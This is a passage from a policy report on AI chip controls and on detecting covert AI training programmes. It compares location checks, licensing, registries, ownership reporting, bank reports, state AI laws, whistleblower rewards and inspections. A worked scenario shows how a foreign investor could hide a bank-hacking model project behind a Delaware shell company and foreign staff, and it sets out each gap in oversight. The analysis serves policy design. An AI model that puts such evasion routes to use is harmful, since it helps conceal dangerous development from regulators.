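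The objection is much stronger against offline licensing than against location checks. A location check only requires the chip to respond to a query, and it does not expose the data the chip is processing. Offline licensing gives the licensing body the power to shut the chip down. If that body made a mistake, or a hacker took it offline, hospitals and banks could lose computing they relied on. Longer licences would reduce that danger but would also give a smuggler more time to use a chip before its licence expired.

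Any new feature could also contain a security flaw. IAPS and AI Frontiers favour simple software that uses the chips' existing features, which should add fewer weaknesses than a new processor with access to the chip's memory. It would still be sensible to let outside experts test the software before the law requires millions of chips to run it.

Manufacturers worry about losing sales because foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company or regulator. China's complaint shows that this worry is reasonable, whether or not the accusation was true. For now, many customers have few good alternatives. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If its output grows, customers who dislike tracking will find it easier to buy from Huawei instead, and the scheme will not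 cover those chips.

Governments could also abuse the controls. A government could use a record of every advanced chip to put pressure on a foreign rival or a domestic critic, and control over licences would be even more useful. CSET suggests that an independent organisation approved by BIS should run the location servers. The CAIS Action Fund points out that under the bill companies would prove where their chips were, so the government would not track them directly. These are good answers for location checks but less convincing for licensing, because a government that approves the licensing body could also pressure it to refuse a renewal.

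Critics also doubt that location is worth knowing, because it doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China. This is true, and it is why cloud providers also have to check their customers. But if a company claims to have 10,000 chips in Singapore and none of them responds from there, it needs to explain why, whoever its customers are.

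### What the mechanisms would do to each size of programme

The table assumes that a mechanism works as designed and that the programme uses new chips covered by it.

| Mechanism | Small aim | Middle aim | Large aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Could reveal that a few chips are missing, but investigators may not follow it up | Could reveal several hundred smuggled chips | Could make bulk diversion visible within days |
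| Registry | Lists a few chips among millions | Shows which company has the chips, but not necessarily its real owner | Makes it very hard to buy enough chips unnoticed |
| Offline licensing | Could disable smuggled chips | Could end the work if the actor can't renew | Could stop a long run before it finishes |
| Cluster limits | No effect, because the work fits on 128 chips | Allow most experiments but prevent large tests | Prevent ordinary training of a frontier model |
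| Reports of use | Unlikely to reveal the purpose | Could reveal undeclared research | Could reveal an undeclared training run |

An actor with the small aim could avoid all these controls by using hardware they don't cover. Many millions of chips are already in use, and a downloaded model will keep running on an old chip as long as the chip works. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, and the Chip Security Act covers only high-performance AI chips. A good consumer card can already run gpt-oss-20b, and tracking every gaming computer would be far more intrusive than tracking data centres.

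An actor with the middle aim could also start with old chips, but assembling several hundred would get harder as registered chips replaced them. If the actor used new chips, cluster limits would still allow a team with 1,000 chips to run about eight separate groups of experiments, each with far more chips than many past innovations needed. But the limits would make it hard to check whether a promising idea still worked in a much larger model, which is where small teams are already weakest.

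These controls would hinder the large aim most, because it would be hard to collect tens of thousands of old chips without drawing attention. A rogue actor might instead buy chips from a maker outside the scheme, such as Huawei. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 was roughly comparable to the H100, and 20,000 chips would be a tenth of the company's estimated production that year. But Chinese companies want more of these chips than Huawei can make, so a private buyer would probably need the Chinese government's consent.

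These controls might not stop a rich actor who bought new chips lawfully, installed them at the declared address and lied only about their purpose. The chips would pass every location check, and the registry entry would be correct. If licensing existed, the front company would have to repeat the lie at each renewal, perhaps every month, to officials who could ask for accounts, staff lists or a visit. Whether they asked would depend on whether any law gave them a reason to care what the chips were computing.

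## Who would notice, and under which country's law

Very few officials have reason to ask what a company's chips are computing. If the owner, the company, the staff and the chips are all in different countries, each official also sees only part of the programme.

Suppose a rich investor in Switzerland wants an AI model that can break into banks. The investor forms a limited liability company in Delaware, which claims to develop software-testing tools. The company hires 20 engineers in Poland, buys 500 H100s for about $17.5 million, and keeps the chips in a commercial data centre in Malaysia. Three of the engineers know the real purpose, while the other 17 think they are improving a tool that finds mistakes in code.

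### What each country could see

| Who | What they could lawfully see | Why they might look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss bank and tax office | The investor's wealth and the transfers to Delaware | Undeclared income, or money of unclear origin |
| State of Delaware | The company's name and its local agent | Unpaid fees |
| The company's American bank | The owner it declares and every payment | Payments that don't fit the stated business |
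| BIS, the US export agency | The licence application, with the buyer and the declared use | A duty to review it, because chips for Malaysia now need a licence |
| Polish tax office | The engineers' income from an American client | Unpaid tax |
| Malaysian data centre and power company | A steady load of about 800 kilowatts, too small for satellites to single out | Unpaid bills |

All of this would look normal for a start-up. BIS is the only authority in the table that would routinely ask what the chips were for, and only because of where they were going. The exclusion that Morrison Foerster describe for American buyers probably wouldn't cover a company run from Switzerland. If the chips were in Poland, the company generally wouldn't need a licence.

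The authorities could combine this information if one of them became suspicious. Financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group, and police can ask another country for evidence, although a formal request often takes months. Many countries help only if the conduct is a crime under their own law too. Breaking into banks is a crime in all four countries, and private work on weapons of mass destruction should be one everywhere under Resolution 1540. A ban on AI research that only some countries adopted would be much harder to enforce this way, because a country without the ban might refuse to search the data centre.

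### Ownership registers

A register of beneficial owners would be the simplest way to link the investor to the chips. The US Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, who owned or controlled them. Investigators could search it, though it was closed to the public. Such records help investigators identify people who hide behind shell companies, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Challenges Federal Rule Weakening Financial Transparency Requirements* (2026).

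In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the old duty as a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and announces that FinCEN will delete what US persons have already reported.

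Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the reporting duty now covers only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States. The investor's company would be exempt because it was formed in Delaware, even though its owner is foreign. A Swiss company registered to do business in Delaware might have to report the same owner. The exemption also covers domestic shell companies like the $625 Nevada holding company in the Reedley case.

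The exemption may not last. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the act, according to the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They also asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting old records. Sidley says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

Even a full register would depend on companies telling the truth, and the investor could register a nominee as the owner. But a false entry would give the police someone to question and an offence to charge. Registers also mainly cover their own country's companies. EU countries keep registers too, but Poland's would not help because the investor has no Polish company.

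The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *STOP Shells Act* (2025) would add together the direct and indirect holdings of blacklisted firms when applying the 50 per cent threshold for export licensing. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a buyer and another owned 25 per cent, the buyer would need a licence. The bill would make no difference in the case of the Swiss investor, who is not on any list, and it would not create a register.

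The Commerce Department issued a similar rule in September 2025 but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### What the banks would report

Banks would see more of the programme than anyone else outside it. Since 2018 American banks have had to ask most new company customers who controls them and who owns 25 per cent or more. They must also report to FinCEN any transaction of $5,000 or more that they suspect involves crime or that seems to have no lawful purpose, and they may not tell the customer that they have reported it.

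The bank used by the investor's company would have little to report, because it would expect a software company with a wealthy backer to buy servers and pay engineers. It might become suspicious if the money didn't fit the business, as with the Tampa property company that exported AI chips. An investor who paid openly from a Swiss account in their own name would avoid that mismatch but would be easy to find once anyone looked.

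A report doesn't necessarily start an investigation either. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, and investigators often search them for a name they already have, so the reports are probably better for following up a tip than for discovering an unknown programme. The House Select Committee on the CCP similarly calls export enforcement "largely reactive", because it often begins only after the goods have changed hands.

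An agreement that restricted AI research could make financial records more useful. Scher suggests looking for payments for chip rentals as well as signs of hiring. If few companies could lawfully do such research, payments to a data centre and to several machine-learning engineers would stand out, whereas at present thousands of companies make similar payments.

### AI disclosure laws

California and New York have passed laws about the most powerful AI models, but neither would apply to the investor's programme. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 H100s would need about 16 years to perform that many.

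The duties under SB 53 depend on the size of the model and on the developer's revenue.

| Developer | Main duties in California |
|---|---|
| Has not trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | None |
| Trains one, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a report when releasing the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
| Trains one, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

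Revenue is a poor measure of how much a private actor can spend. The law adds together the revenue of companies under common control, so a billionaire who owned a supermarket chain could count as a large developer, while an equally rich person who had sold the chain and was spending the proceeds might not.

The reporting rules also leave room for secrecy. A developer must issue the public report only when it makes a model available to someone else, so a smaller developer who trained a huge model and kept it private would not have to report anything until a serious incident occurred. The developer itself must then report the incident to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk, and an organiser who was hiding the whole programme would be unlikely to do so.

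California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation. From January 2027, the law also requires a yearly review of its definitions. The review must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a particular developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Like California's law, it places heavier duties on large developers than on the rest, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Before the governor signed the final version, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* described a disclosure statement that large developers would have to file before developing or operating a frontier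 model in the state.

New York is still building the staff to enforce its law. Its new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Both will probably spend most of their time on companies that have registered. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would matter little to a rich actor who expected exposure to end the programme anyway.

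These laws are better suited to Kokotajlo's worry about well-known companies. California requires large developers to assess risks from models they use only internally, and it receives those assessments in confidence. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials compare reports from known companies, but it would not find a company that never filed one.

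### Scher's mechanisms for finding covert projects

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, but only eight target covert projects. Of the rest, 17 monitor declared organisations or chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher ranks the eight informally by costs and benefits, with whistleblowers first and sting operations last.

The model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. It also lets people report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. For secret AI projects, Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could matter a great deal to someone who worked for a violent group or a hostile state.

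American chip controls may soon have a similar scheme. The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report an export violation 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected. People who are not US citizens could apply, and could at first report anonymously through a lawyer. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's bill tracker, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

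One of the three informed engineers in Poland could claim a reward if the investor's company had lied to get its export licence. If BIS collected a $10 million fine, the reward would be between $1 million and $3 million. But if BIS collected nothing because the company had spent all its money, the engineer would get nothing. The engineer would also have to admit to helping. The 17 others would have little to report, because the work they saw was lawful.

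Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. Rewards should work better against a private actor than against a state, because a private actor can't punish an informer through the courts. Rewards would work less well against a sect like Aum, whose members believed in what they were doing.

Intelligence agencies can watch people and organisations that already look risky, or search for projects they don't know about. Scher expects the search for unknown AI projects to be harder than past searches for secret weapons programmes, because AI research leaves little physical evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could do the same to catch violators who publish their results.

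Interviews would be much better for enforcing a research ban than for uncovering a hidden purpose. Any of the 20 engineers could reveal that the investor's research was illegal by describing an ordinary day at work, but if only its purpose were illegal, 17 of them could answer every question honestly without helping the investigators. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could supervise interviews to prevent abuse.

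A search of the team's records would probably settle the matter, but permission for one is hard to get in another country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this right since the convention came into force in 1997. One likely reason is that a public accusation damages relations between governments, especially if the inspectors find nothing.

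Investigating private programmes may not require such a strong power. The Malaysian government has no obvious reason to protect a Swiss investor, so its police could search the data centre under Malaysian law once they had evidence of a crime. International inspections would matter more if a local official were taking bribes or a state were protecting the programme. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches.

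Sting operations could catch researchers as well as people who rent or sell chips to secret projects. Police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. A sting would be unlikely to catch the investor, who bought chips from an ordinary supplier and hired people for an apparently lawful job. It would work better against an actor who had to use a black market.

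Scher's other two ideas would add less. National leaders could order officials to report secret projects, as in 1973, when CIA Director James Schlesinger ordered the agency's staff to report activities outside its charter. But a private actor's employees do not take orders from a government. Lie detectors could support interviews, but the US National Research Council found in 2003 that the evidence did not show that they were reliable for screening staff.

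### What could start now

| Mechanism | Available now | What would need a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | For securities fraud, and for chip exports if the bill becomes law | Rewards and asylum that all members recognise for reports of banned research |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes, within each country's own law | A promise not to interfere with other countries' monitoring |
| Interviews | In a criminal investigation | A right for inspectors to question researchers in other countries |
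| Search warrants | With evidence of a crime, usually in one country at a time | Short-notice inspections across borders |
| Stings | For existing crimes, where national law allows | Agreed rules for joint operations against banned research |

Any country could pass most of the laws in the middle column on its own. It could also make it a crime to run a large secret training programme, which would give its police a reason to search. A treaty would be necessary if the people or equipment were in a country whose government did not want to help. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START offer a precedent for the second row, because they barred the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, from interfering with each other's monitoring.

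### The costs of looking

Scher warns of political repression and of leaks of the secrets that inspectors collect. These dangers vary greatly by mechanism. A whistleblower hotline affects hardly anyone who has nothing to report, whereas software that records everything on researchers' computers affects all of them.

Mass screening would also flag many innocent people. Suppose inspectors used a lie test on 30,000 AI researchers, 20 of whom worked on a secret project. If the test caught 80 per cent of the liars and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, it would identify 16 guilty people and about 1,500 innocent ones. Investigators would have to question all of them, and some innocent people's careers might suffer even if investigators later used records to clear them. Scher thinks weak evidence could still justify looking further, which is fair only if a failed test has no other consequences.

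Universities would have particular reason to worry about a research ban. Some of Scher's proposals for declared organisations would require researchers to register their plans, submit papers for review before publication, or work in secure rooms without personal devices. American law already treats nuclear weapons designs as secret by default and lets the government block the publication of some patents. Computer scientists, however, often share their code as they write it. If the ban's boundary were vague, cautious researchers would probably avoid lawful topics close to it.

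New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. A rich actor could in principle fund a university laboratory to use this exemption, but students, visitors and published papers would make the work hard to keep secret.

The same form takes up a larger share of a small company's time than a large company's. The Treasury made this argument against ownership reporting, and it applies to AI rules too. The revenue threshold in the state laws spares small companies the heaviest duties. But many ordinary start-ups and university groups could own more than 16 H100s, which cost about $560,000, and would then have to register under the draft treaty.

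Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can focus on scale and money. Baker and colleagues, whose plan covers only large-scale computing, suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Automated tools could check code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to read everything. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely, a difference that will matter more if AI does most of the research.

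A limit based on purchase price could cover smaller programmes than Baker and colleagues' plan does. If sellers had to verify the real owner behind any chip purchase above $10 million, the rule would cover the Swiss investor's $17.5 million order without affecting a university group with 16 chips. It would miss a small programme with 100 H100s, which cost about $3.5 million, and a limit low enough to include that programme would also cover many ordinary businesses. The investor could also split the order among four companies, so sellers would need a way to find out that the four had the same owner.
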